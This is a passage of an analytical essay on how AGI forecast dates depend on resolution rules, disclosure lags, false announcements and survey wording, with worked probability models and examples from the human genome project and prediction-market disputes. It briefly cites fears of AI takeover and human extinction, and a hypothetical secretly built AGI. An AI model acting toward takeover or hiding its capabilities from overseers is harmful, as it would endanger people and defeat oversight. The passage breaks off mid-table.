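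Walgate's *Public or private?* reports that at a press conference in London the same day, a manager on the public project said that it had covered 97% of the genome. But the project had sequenced only 87%, and only 24% had reached the target accuracy of 99.99%. The next day, a trade publication ran the headline *Human genome sequence declared finished at White House ceremony* (Bioprocess Online, 2000). Anyone who relied on that headline would have recorded the draft's date as the date of the finished sequence.

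The timing of the ceremony was partly political. Sulston (2002), who directed the public project's British laboratory, writes in *The Common Thread* that Clinton was tired of the quarrel between the two projects and sent his science adviser a note saying "Fix it…make these guys work together". The projects' leaders met in secret and agreed on a joint announcement. The public project had officially planned to keep any June announcement low-key and celebrate when it published the work, which it expected to do in September.

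In April 2000, Francis Collins, the head of the public project, told a conference that any claim in the next two years to have finished the sequence would be untrue. His department partly retracted his remarks after Celera's share price fell. The public project announced the finished sequence in April 2003.

An AI company could create a similar gap by improving a product without changing its name. Suppose Larkfield launches its system in November 2030, but the system cannot remember anything from one week to the next. An update in April 2031 adds that memory, so the system now meets the definition. In June, a resolver decides that "the Larkfield system" qualifies and records the November launch date, which is five months before any qualifying system existed.

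Under the Metaculus rule, the answer should be April, or whenever Larkfield first describes the working memory in public, because the report has to cover the system's capabilities as well as the system. The resolver might still choose November if the company had promised the memory at the launch. Whether that is an error depends on whether the two versions count as one system. If they are different systems, the resolver has dated the wrong one. If they are one system that changed, Larkfield had built it by November but it was not yet an AGI, so "built" could refer either to the system's creation or to its becoming an AGI.

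For some questions, Larkfield's launch would not affect the date. Manifold's *AGI When?*, for example, asks for the year in which an AI system "exists" that can pass a demanding Turing test. The resolver would have to work out when the ability first appeared, using whatever records the company chose to release.

### A standard that rises later

The public project's April 2003 announcement met the project's own standard. NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), from the American institute that led much of the work, defines a "finished" sequence as one with fewer than one error per 10,000 letters. The definition allowed gaps where the technology of the time could not read the DNA reliably. The White House's *Joint Proclamation by the Heads of Government of Six Countries* (2003) was less careful, claiming that scientists had decoded "all the chapters of the instruction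 book of human life".

About 8% of the genome was still missing. Researchers later read the rest with better machines, and NHGRI's *Researchers generate the first complete, gapless sequence of a human genome* (2022) announced the result. That sequence still lacked a Y chromosome, because the cells they used did not have one. *The complete sequence of a human Y chromosome* (2023) supplied that last chromosome.

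| Date | What scientists announced | How much they had |
|---|---|---|
| June 2000 | A working draft | 90% of the gene-containing part, with about 150,000 gaps |
| April 2003 | A finished sequence | 99% of the gene-containing part, with fewer than 400 gaps, and about 92% of the whole genome |
| March 2022 | A complete, gapless sequence | Every chromosome except the Y |
| August 2023 | A complete Y chromosome | The last missing chromosome |

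A question asking when scientists would "sequence the human genome" could have resolved to any of these dates. Reuters' *Scientists publish the first complete human genome* (2022) describes the 2003 sequence as "then billed as" complete. The scientists had done what they claimed in 2003, by their own definition, but by 2022 readers expected more from the word "complete".

The same thing could happen to an AGI date. A panel might accept a system as AGI in 2028, and by 2033 most people might expect an AGI to run a business unaided, which the 2028 system could not do. The old date would then look five years too early, or more if no system had yet met the new standard. It would still be correct under the old standard, so the argument would still hold. Brockman's suggestion that people will look back and date AGI to about September 2026 could also fail if the standard rises.

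People may have a good reason to raise a standard, such as discovering that the old test measured the wrong thing, as many concluded about five-minute conversations after Eugene Goostman. In that case, the 2028 system never had the ability they cared about. But they may also raise it only because they have got used to what machines can do. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises an article by Deni Ellis Béchard, who argued that a person from 1995 might consider today's AI superhuman, and that GPT-4.5's success in a Turing test "barely made the news". If familiarity is the only reason for the new standard, it is hard to see why the old date should be wrong.

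Question writers sometimes change the label or the criteria. Metaculus kept the weak question's four tasks but stopped calling a system that could do them an AGI. If a system had passed while the old title was in use, its date would have been recorded as the date of the first AGI, and later readers would have regarded it as the date of something less than AGI. According to a caveat quoted in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, the draft criteria of *AGI When?* "may be updated to better match the spirit of the question". The author can therefore repair a bad test before a system passes it, but a system that would have qualified under one draft might fail under the next.

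### Is only the label wrong?

A good reply to many of these cases is that a question's date is correct if the resolver followed the question's rules. Forecasters agreed to be scored on the criteria, and people who read "AGI" in the title and ignored the criteria misled themselves. If a system does the four tasks in 2028, 2028 is the right answer to question 5121, whether or not anyone would trust the system to run a company.

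The reply works if a system passes a weak test, or if the standard is raised later. In both cases a real event happened on the recorded date, and the only mistake was calling it AGI. The reply also works for Kalshi's contract on OpenAI, where the recorded date would be correct even if the announcement were false.

The reply fails when a resolver accepts a false claim about a system's abilities or combines the achievements of several systems. No single system met the criteria in those cases, so the date is wrong under the question's own rules. The resolver's judgment does not make the date correct by definition, even though Metaculus asks for a system "judged" to satisfy the criteria. If it did, no ruling could ever be mistaken, and Metaculus would have no reason to allow itself to correct one.

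Even where the reply works, it depends on forecasters reading past the title. Some probably estimate when a system will do the four tasks, and others when AGI as they understand it will arrive. The community median combines both groups' answers, so a misleading title can affect the forecast as well as how the public reads it.

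## What does an unclear date do to the meaning of a forecast?

Forecasters who agree completely about the pace of AI research can still give different dates for AGI. One may be forecasting when the system is developed, another when the public learns of it, and a third the date the question's resolver will enter. Simple probability theory shows how far apart these forecasts should be and which pairs contradict each other.

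### A test for pairs of forecasts

If no one announces AGI before it is developed, the public date is the development date plus the disclosure lag. The probability that the public knows about AGI by a given day therefore cannot exceed the probability that it has been developed by that day.

A forecaster who gives a 45% chance that the public will know by the end of 2030 that AGI has been developed, but only a 40% chance that it will have been developed by then, has made a mistake. Kalshi prices contained the same kind of mistake when they implied that an announcement was less likely by a later deadline than by an earlier one.

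The two figures are consistent if the forecaster swaps them. A 45% chance of development and a 40% chance of public knowledge by the end of 2030 leave a 5% chance that an AGI will exist in secret on that day. There is a 60% chance that the public will still know of none, and in that case the forecaster should put the chance that one already exists at 5/60, or about 8%. In general, if D is the chance of development by some day and P is the chance of public knowledge by that day, the chance of a secret AGI given that the public knows of none is (D − P) / (1 − P).

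The test applies to every date, so comparing medians is not enough. A group might give medians of 2032 for development and 2033 for public knowledge, which are in the right order, but still fail the test by giving a 15% chance of development by 2028 and a 20% chance of public knowledge by then. The test works only if both forecasts use the same definition of AGI and come from the same people at about the same time. It doesn't work for comparing Kalshi's prices with Metaculus's medians, because Kalshi lets the company choose the definition.

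### A worked example

Suppose that AGI development has a constant rate of 10% a year. The chance that no AGI exists after t years is then e^(−0.1t). The chance of development in the first year is 9.5% rather than 10%, because the rate applies continuously to the shrinking chance that AGI doesn't exist yet. The chance that no AGI exists falls to one half after 6.9 years, which is the median time to development.

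Suppose also that the disclosure lag follows an exponential distribution with a mean of one year. The chance that a secret AGI stays secret for another t years is then e^(−t), no matter how long it has already been secret. About 22% of lags would be shorter than three months, and 5% would be longer than three years.

The public does not know of an AGI after t years if none exists, or if someone developed one earlier and it is still secret. Adding up the chances for every possible moment of development gives

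(e^(−0.1t) − 0.1e^(−t)) / 0.9

which falls to one half after 8.0 years. The two medians are slightly more than a year apart, while the median lag is only 0.7 years, so subtracting one median from the other does not give the typical lag.

Finally, suppose that false announcements that the resolver would accept arrive independently at a rate of 5% a year. The resolver enters the date of the first accepted announcement, true or false. The chance that the question is still open after t years is the expression above times e^(−0.05t). This chance falls to one half after 5.3 years.

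| Date | Chance within 5 years | Chance within 10 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development date | 39% | 63% | 6.9 years |
| Public date | 33% | 59% | 8.0 years |
| Recorded date | 48% | 75% | 5.3 years |

The median recorded date is 1.6 years earlier than the median development date, although nothing in the example makes AGI arrive sooner. The recorded date is also more likely than the development date to fall within five years, and the same is true for ten years. These two forecasts make sense for a forecaster who expects the resolver to accept some false claims, though someone who saw only the forecasts might think they failed the consistency test.

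Until an AGI exists, the annual rate is 10% for developing one and 5% for false announcements. A false announcement therefore comes before development, and is premature, in one third of cases (5 out of 15). In another 3.2% of cases, a false announcement settles the question while a real AGI is still secret. A genuine disclosure settles the remaining 63.5%.

### What public silence implies

If the example were run 1,000 times and stopped after one year, about 905 runs would have no AGI, 60 would have a secret one, and 35 would have one the public knows of. If the public knows of none, only the 965 runs in the first two groups are still possible, so the chance that an AGI already exists is 60 out of 965, or about 6%. That chance rises to 8.5% after two years without a publicly known AGI, and to 9.9% after five.

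The chance that an AGI exists, given silence so far, never goes above 10%. Call this chance q. Developers can build a first AGI only if none exists, so their work raises q at a rate of 0.1 × (1 − q). Continued silence lowers q at a rate of q × (1 − q), because a secret AGI would probably have become public. The net change is (1 − q)(0.1 − q), which is positive while q is below 10% and zero at 10%.

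The limit is the development rate divided by the disclosure rate, and the disclosure rate is one divided by the mean lag. Here the limit is 0.1 / 1, or 10%. If the mean lag were ten years or more, developers would build AGIs at least as fast as secret ones were disclosed, and q would rise towards 100%.

The absence of false announcements makes no difference to these figures, because the example treats them as independent of development.

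### Longer lags and more false claims

The known lags for recent models were at most about seven months, so a mean lag of one year may be too long for the first AGI, unless systems that are still secret have much longer lags. The table keeps the 10% development rate and changes only the mean lag.

| Mean lag | Median public date | Chance of a secret AGI after one silent year | Limit after a long silence |
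|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.2 years | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 8.0 years | 6.2% | 10% |
| 3 years | 10.2 years | 8.2% | 30% |

The recorded date is also sensitive to how often the resolver accepts false claims. With a one-year mean lag and false claims accepted at a rate of 1% a year, the median recorded date is 7.3 years, and a premature announcement comes first 9% of the time. At 10% a year, the median falls to 4.0 years, and a premature announcement comes first half the time.

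If the chance of a false claim is about 1.5% a year, the median recorded date is 6.9 years away, the same as the median development date. The lag makes the recorded date later, false claims make it earlier, and the two effects cancel at the median. But a premature announcement comes before development in 13% of cases. A median can therefore be right for development even though the resolver often enters the wrong date.

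The constant rates behind all these figures are a simplifying assumption, not a finding about AI. A 2021 report by Tom Davidson, explained in Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), also gave AGI the same chance in every year, but treated the size of that chance as unknown. Each year without AGI is then evidence that the chance is low. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, an estimate of 1 in 100 drops to 1 in 200 after 100 years without success. The worked example above instead keeps the development rate at 10%, even after a century without success.

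The rate could also rise. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when each calendar year counted as an attempt, but 15% when each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system counted as one. Both figures look low beside current forecasts, and Epoch AI says one weakness of the framework is that it ignores how close AI systems have come to AGI.

A constant rate makes premature announcements look worse than they probably would be. In the example, when a premature announcement comes first, the first AGI is still ten years away on average, because the rate does not rise with progress. In practice, a false claim is more likely to convince a resolver when systems are already close to the threshold, so the error might be months instead of a decade. False claims would then depend on real development. The lag may also depend on the date, since a long secret would be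 harder to keep with competitors close behind.

### A one-day gap: the 2025 government shutdown

A lot can depend on which event a forecast uses, even when the possible events are only a day apart, as in a prediction market on the US federal government shutdown. President Trump ended the 43-day shutdown by signing a funding bill on 12 November 2025 (Freking, Cappelletti and Brown, 2025, *Trump makes it official*). But Polymarket's contract on the end date depended on when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, announced that the government was no longer shut down. OPM did not update its website until 13 November.

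Squiffs and Capozzalo (2025) report in *End of Gov't Shutdown Brings More Polymarket Drama* that traders put $30 million through the market in four days, and that many bought shares in the 12 November outcome at more than 90 cents. The price peaked at 97 cents before the signing, fell to 72 cents by 11 p.m. and was 1 cent after midnight. Shares bought at the peak lost almost all their value, even though the bill did become law on 12 November.

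The resolution was correct, because the rules named the website and Polymarket had put a banner on the page telling people to read the rules. a16z crypto warns that when traders cannot rely on the resolution process, prices reflect both the event's probability and the ruling traders expect. In this case, the bill was already law at 11 p.m., so the 72-cent price was only a forecast of when someone would update a web page.

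The same rule could have given too early a date. Under Struct's copy of the rule, if OPM had announced on 10 November that the government would reopen on 11 November, the answer would have been 10 November.

Good Judgment Open asked about the same shutdown but counted it as over when funding became law. Forecasters on its page, *When will the US federal government shutdown fully end?* (2025), chose between periods, and the correct one ran from 3 to 17 November. The one-day gap would not have changed that answer. It also did not affect Polymarket's contract on whether the shutdown would end by 15 November, which resolved to yes according to *Will the Government shutdown end by...?* on Accrue, a site that lists such contracts. Two possible dates lead to different answers only if a deadline or the edge of a period falls between them.

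Even the day of the signing depends on the time zone. Squiffs and Capozzalo put it at 9:30 p.m. on 12 November in Washington, when it was already 13 November in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). Metaculus uses UTC unless a question specifies otherwise, so a question there about the date of the signing could have resolved to 13 November.

Polymarket later used a different rule for a possible shutdown in early 2026. According to Accrue's *How long will the Government Shutdown last?*, an OPM announcement still marked the beginning, but the signing of the funding bill marked the end.

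### A sale disclosed after the deadline

A 2026 dispute was closer to the problem of a secret AGI. A Polymarket contract asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May but disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Crypto Valley Journal's *Polymarket UMA dispute over Strategy's Bitcoin sale puts UMA to the test* reports that more than $60 million had traded on the contract.

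UMA's token holders could vote no if they thought the announcement date mattered, yes if they thought the sale date mattered, or "Too Early" if they thought the rules were too vague. Polymarket added a note to the page saying that "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify," as quoted in The Block's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed Strategy bitcoin sale market*. According to COIN360, the May contract resolved to no and the June contract to yes, although the sale took place in May.

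The evidence was about as good as a resolver could get, because the company had given the dates of the sale in a legal filing. People still disagreed about which event the contract meant. Under the same rule, a question with a July deadline for Larkfield's AGI would resolve to no even if the company later published perfect records from March.

### Which date to record

The choice of rule can change a forecast as much as a change of opinion about AI can. In the worked example, the mean lag is one year and false announcements occur at 5% a year. We now assume that outside verification takes six months, passes every true claim and stops four out of five false ones, so the resolver accepts false claims at only 1% a year. We also assume that the ruling follows two months after verification.

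| Date the question records | Median | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 6.9 years | The resolver may learn of it years late, and an older secret system can change it |
| First announcement, without verification | 5.3 years | A false one comes before any AGI exists in a third of cases |
| First announcement that later passes verification | 7.3 years | Forecasters must wait six months to learn whether it counts |
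| Completion of verification | 7.8 years | The date depends partly on how fast the evaluators work |
| Ruling | 7.9 years | The date also depends on the resolver's schedule |

The medians range from 5.3 to 7.9 years, although the beliefs about AI are the same in every case. Most of the difference comes from false announcements, so checking claims matters more than whether the resolver records the date of the announcement, the verification or the ruling. Some mistakes still pass verification in this example, since a premature announcement comes first in one case in 11.

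The ruling date is the easiest of these dates to establish, because the resolver creates it, but also the easiest to influence. Crypto Valley Journal cites a Wall Street Journal investigation which found that the ten largest wallets accounted for more than half the votes in most disputed UMA markets. In about one in five disputes, a voter had a financial stake in the contract.

A resolver who records the development date may know it only roughly. Under Metaculus's rules, a date question resolves to the midpoint of a specified period if it is unclear which point in the period to use. Metaculus gives the example of a question that specifies a day but not a time, which resolves to noon. By analogy, if Larkfield disclosed only that training had ended in March or April 2030, a resolver could enter 31 March.

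### How the date affects scores

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score for a date forecast as the natural logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the recorded date. Suppose a forecaster put 4% on March 2030, when Larkfield developed its system, and 1% on January 2031, when the resolver ruled. The score is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, if the resolver enters March 2030 rather than January 2031. Giving the correct answer to a yes-or-no question 80% instead of 20% raises the score by the same amount.

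The score also depends on when the question ends. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close, and if the question resolves early, the score for the remaining time is zero. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve to yes at any time but to no only at the end. If the average covered only the time before resolution, forecasters could gain by forecasting close to 100% early, when only a yes could end the question, and lowering their forecasts later. Scoring the remaining time as zero removes that advantage, but it can also give a correct forecaster a small score.

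GJ Open compares each user's error with the median user's error day by day, so there too the closing date determines which forecasts count.

Retroactive closing moves a question's closing time earlier so that later forecasts do not count, which prevents people from improving their scores by copying the news. An early Metaculus draft policy, since marked obsolete, allowed it when the timing of an event does not affect the outcome, such as whether a rocket launch will succeed when nobody knows the launch date. The draft advised against it for an event that may not happen and whose chance of happening is roughly constant over time, which is how the worked example treats AGI.

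For example, suppose a question asks whether AGI will exist by the end of the second year, and the first year has passed with no announcement of AGI. Suppose also that the resolver will wait long enough to learn of any secret system. There is a 6% chance that an AGI already exists and, if not, a 9.5% chance that one will be developed during the second year. The best forecast is therefore about 15%.

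But if the platform closes the question retroactively at the development date, today's forecast counts only if no AGI exists today. The best forecast falls to 9.5%, because a forecaster would never receive credit for allowing for a secret AGI. The community forecast would then underestimate the probability that AGI will exist by the deadline.

Annulment can have a similar effect. If Metaculus annulled a question whenever someone discovered that the first AGI was older than the question, nobody would receive a score in those cases. Forecasters would then do best to forecast as if no AGI existed when the question opened, whatever they believed.

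*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. A human expert reviewed a sample of 100 of the paper's own machine-written questions and found that three needed annulment because data were unavailable, in one case because a government shutdown had stopped the data collection. An AGI question that relied on a private company's records could also be annulled if those records were unavailable.

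### Keeping probability on the past

When a question records the public date, each day that passes without an announcement rules out one more possible answer. On the two Metaculus questions, though, a past date can still be right if the resolver later accepts a system that a company had already described. A question that records the development date may also have a past answer, because a secret AGI may already exist, so a forecaster who puts all the probability on future dates is claiming to know that none does.

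In the worked example, after a long period without an announcement, a forecaster should assign about a 10% probability to the first AGI having already been built in secret. Most of that probability belongs in recent months, because an older secret would probably have come out. About 6% falls in the past year, 2.4% in the year before and 1.7% earlier.

Suppose the question covers 50 years, and a company reveals that it developed an AGI six months ago. If a forecaster spread 6% over the year containing that date, their curve is three times as high there as a flat forecast, which gives a log score of ln 3, or about 1.1. A forecaster who put nothing on the past has only the minimum height of 0.01 that Metaculus adds to every curve, which gives a log score of about −4.6. If no secret AGI exists, keeping 10% on the past reduces the log score by only about 0.1, because it lowers the rest of the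 curve by a tenth.

It also changes the median. After a long silence, the median development date is 5.9 years ahead if the forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI has already been developed, and 6.9 years ahead if the forecaster assumes that no AGI exists yet. The median public date also moves, from 6.9 to 8.0 years ahead. A forecaster who treats silence as proof that no AGI exists therefore dates both events about a year too late.

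## How far do wording and conditions move the forecast date?

In the worked example, the choice of which date to record moved the median by up to 2.6 years, but the choice of event can move it by decades. The best evidence comes from asking the same group of people differently worded questions, because separate groups may also disagree about AI itself.

### Every task or every occupation

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) sets out the two definitions of full automation that the project uses. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions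 concern what is feasible, so they can be met even if no employer replaces anyone.

AI Impacts asked some participants about tasks and others about occupations, according to the forum post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Both groups came from the same population, so a large gap between their answers is probably due to the questions. The medians for the 2022 and 2023 surveys come from the peer-reviewed paper by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues. Those for the survey published in September 2026 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

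| Survey taken | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the newest answers 21 months after collecting them. It had emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because AI Impacts drew its sample from six venues where those companies now publish less.

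An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of labor should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but respondents put it 56 years later. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group's forecasts fail the consistency test from the previous section.

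Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that the questions differ in more than their definitions. People in the occupations group first forecast the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon. Thinking about those jobs first may well lead them to give a later date for automating all occupations. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption.

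That assumption is unlikely to explain most of the gap. If the tasks group would otherwise have put an 80% chance on machines doing every task by 2098, they would have to see a 38% chance of a disruption that prevents it to bring their forecast down to 50%. Sarma and colleagues suggest a different reason for a later date, which is that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition requires only that machines could do the work.

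The forecast date also depends on which quantity respondents are asked to estimate. AI Impacts gave some respondents a number of years and asked for a probability, and asked others the reverse. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing differences can shift the estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations and reporting two points on the combined curve instead of a median. By that method, respondents gave a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This range summarizes the answers better than either median alone. But it mixes the respondents' uncertainty about AI with the effect of the wording, so a reader cannot tell how much of the 55 years comes from each.

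### A list of tests or a philosopher's word

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people who had predicted accurately in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. Hadshar reports their answers to two questions about AGI in a post written with the institute.

One question was when a single system that could do four things would be "trained, tested, and publicly known of". The list resembles the one in Metaculus's strong question, with *Montezuma's Revenge* in place of the model car. The other question was how likely Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, was to affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

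| Group | Median date for the test list | Bostrom by 2030 | Bostrom by 2050 | Bostrom by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Experts | 2046 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |

The Bostrom question did not ask for a median, but the percentages allow an estimate. The superforecasters' probability reaches 50% in about 2077 if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2100, or in about 2070 if the yearly chance is constant over that period. That puts Bostrom's affirmation 10 to 17 years after their date for the test list. The same two methods give 2053 and 2056 for the experts, 7 to 10 years after their date for the tests.

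A later date for the Bostrom question makes sense, since he might want to see more than four tasks and also has to say he is convinced. But the samples were small, and the two questions may not have been answered by the same people. At most 34 superforecasters and 24 experts answered the test-list question, and at most 32 superforecasters and 15 experts answered the one about Bostrom.

A survey after the tournament gives a cleaner comparison. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation of the world, and "transformative AI" as a year in which the world economy is more than 15% larger than in any previous year. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave AGI a median probability of 13% by 2070 and transformative AI 3.8%. The experts gave 25% and 16%. The deadline and the people were essentially the same for both questions, so the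 difference in each group's answers comes from the definitions.

The superforecasters' 13% is also far below the 42% to 50% that the Bostrom answers imply for 2070. Wording may not explain the whole gap, because fewer than half as many superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question and the later survey did not reward accuracy. The release of ChatGPT during the survey period is an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have raised the forecasts.

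### From 2050 to an unconditional date

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a system on commercial sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour. A footnote in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) instead requires better than "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks. A system at the 95th percentile could meet the definition in the main text but not the one in the footnote.

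Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They also gave the year they expect this to happen, if it does. The median expert gave 80% and 2050. The date is conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, so it does not mean that experts see a 50% chance by 2050. The unconditional probability for any year is the conditional probability multiplied by 80%.

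| By the end of | Chance, given agreement before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). That is midway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the unconditional median is about 2057 if the probability is spread evenly between those years. If the experts had given less than a 50% chance of agreement before 2100, the unconditional median could not fall before 2100, however early the conditional median was.

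The calculation treats the median answers as if they came from one person. Suppose three panelists give 100%, 80% and 50% for agreement before 2100. Given agreement, they put the chance that it comes by 2050 at 50%, 90% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own unconditional probabilities are 50%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 50%. The group's unconditional median date is therefore 2050, not seven years later. Only the individual answers can show whether something similar happened in the real panel.

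The remaining 20% covers futures with no AGI this century, futures in which AGI exists but most panelists deny it, and futures in which the panel has disbanded.

In an earlier question, the institute asked the panel what percentage of panelists would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress in 2030. The average expert expected 23% to choose the "rapid" one, and the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that the question had not asked for a probability. A forecaster might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that everybody will vote for "rapid", or because they are sure that progress will be hard to classify and 23 panelists in 100 will call it rapid. The institute later reworded the result, according to a comment on Forecasting Research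 Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability of a majority, though the answer is still a forecast of a vote.

### Conditions that headlines leave out

The abstract of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, gives its forecast for tasks on the condition that "science continues undisrupted." A nuclear war or severe pandemic that disrupted science before 2047, the median date, would therefore not make the forecast wrong. If a respondent gives a 50% chance by the median date under that condition, but also sees a 10% chance of a disruption that prevents the event before then, the unconditional chance by that date is 45%.

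Most questions also need someone left to resolve them, which could be a minor practical problem, as with the Bostrom question. Bostrom was born in 1973 and would turn 127 in 2100, so the high probabilities for that year make sense only if forecasters expected him to live that long, expected him to affirm AGI decades earlier, or assumed someone else could stand in for him.

AGI could also leave nobody to resolve the question, which gives forecasters who care only about their scores a reason to answer lower. In the survey published in September 2026, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by 2042 and thinks that in one case in ten it would leave nobody to resolve the question. Of 100 possible futures, 50 have AGI by then, and in 5 of those nobody can enter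 a result. If the forecaster cares only about being scored, they should ignore those 5 and answer 45 out of 95, or about 47%.

The effect is small at 10% but grows as forecasters become more pessimistic. If half of the futures with AGI left no one to resolve the question, the answer would be 25 out of 75, or 33%. A few forecasters are alarmed enough for this to matter. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine describes the view that an overthrow could come that soon as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover.

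Some forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, said it expected a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", according to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The group also urges companies and governments to slow down. A substantial slowdown would make the forecast's assumption false, so the forecast would not be wrong if no such system arrived in 2027.

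Suppose a forecaster gives the system a 60% chance in 2027 without a slowdown, a 10% chance with one, and a 25% chance that a slowdown occurs. The unconditional probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. Dropping the no-slowdown condition therefore moves the forecast from likely to slightly unlikely, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the technology haven't changed.

### Feasible, built, sold or agreed

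A forecast may also give the date when an achievement becomes feasible, when a company has it, or when customers can buy it. AI Impacts' definitions require only feasibility, which could come before anyone chooses to build the system. The Forecasting Research Institute requires a product on sale at a limited price and the agreement of a majority of its panel. Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and the transformation of society because these can happen at different times.

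The AI Futures Project forecasts when an ability will exist inside a company. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all of its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The definition doesn't require the company to lay anyone off or disclose its preference. In the three months to April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for this point moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved its timelines slightly earlier again.

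All of these are development dates, so a forecast of when the public will know would have to add the disclosure lag. Even afterwards, outsiders can't easily check when a company developed an automated coder, because the definition depends on what managers would choose in a situation they never face.

### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions account for "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI dates. They add that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They do not estimate how much of the disagreement comes from definitions, but some of the forecasts give an idea of how much has nothing to do with wording.

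In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected the test list to be met 14 years later than experts did, although both groups answered the same question. On the day the tournament forecasts closed, Metaculus's median for its strong question was 2040, earlier than either group's date. The Metaculus question has the model car in place of the Atari game, which should, if anything, have made its date later. In that year, the choice of forecasters affected the date about as much as the choice between four tests and Bostrom's opinion as the criterion.

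Forecasters disagree even when a question specifies a precise measurement. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts at least eight hours, as measured by METR. Superforecasters gave a median of 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037. Superforecasters and experts were two years apart on this question and only three years apart on AGI, at 2047 and 2050, although the definition of AGI leaves more room for interpretation.

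New evidence can move a date while the wording stays fixed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's November report on the pace of research at Anthropic. thezvi, after reading the same report, put the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The report's redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge who is right, and Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who said it "is missing too much". Although the report alarmed much of the field, it moved Lifland's date by three years, whereas AI Impacts got a difference of 56 years by asking about occupations instead of tasks.

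A looser definition can put AGI in the past. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, defining AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small and the respondents differ from those in the other surveys, so the poll cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to the definition.

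### Which current forecasts can be compared?

The table uses the latest figures for each question, though the researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024. "Nobody" means the forecast has no formal resolver.

| Source | Event | Who decides | Date recorded | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
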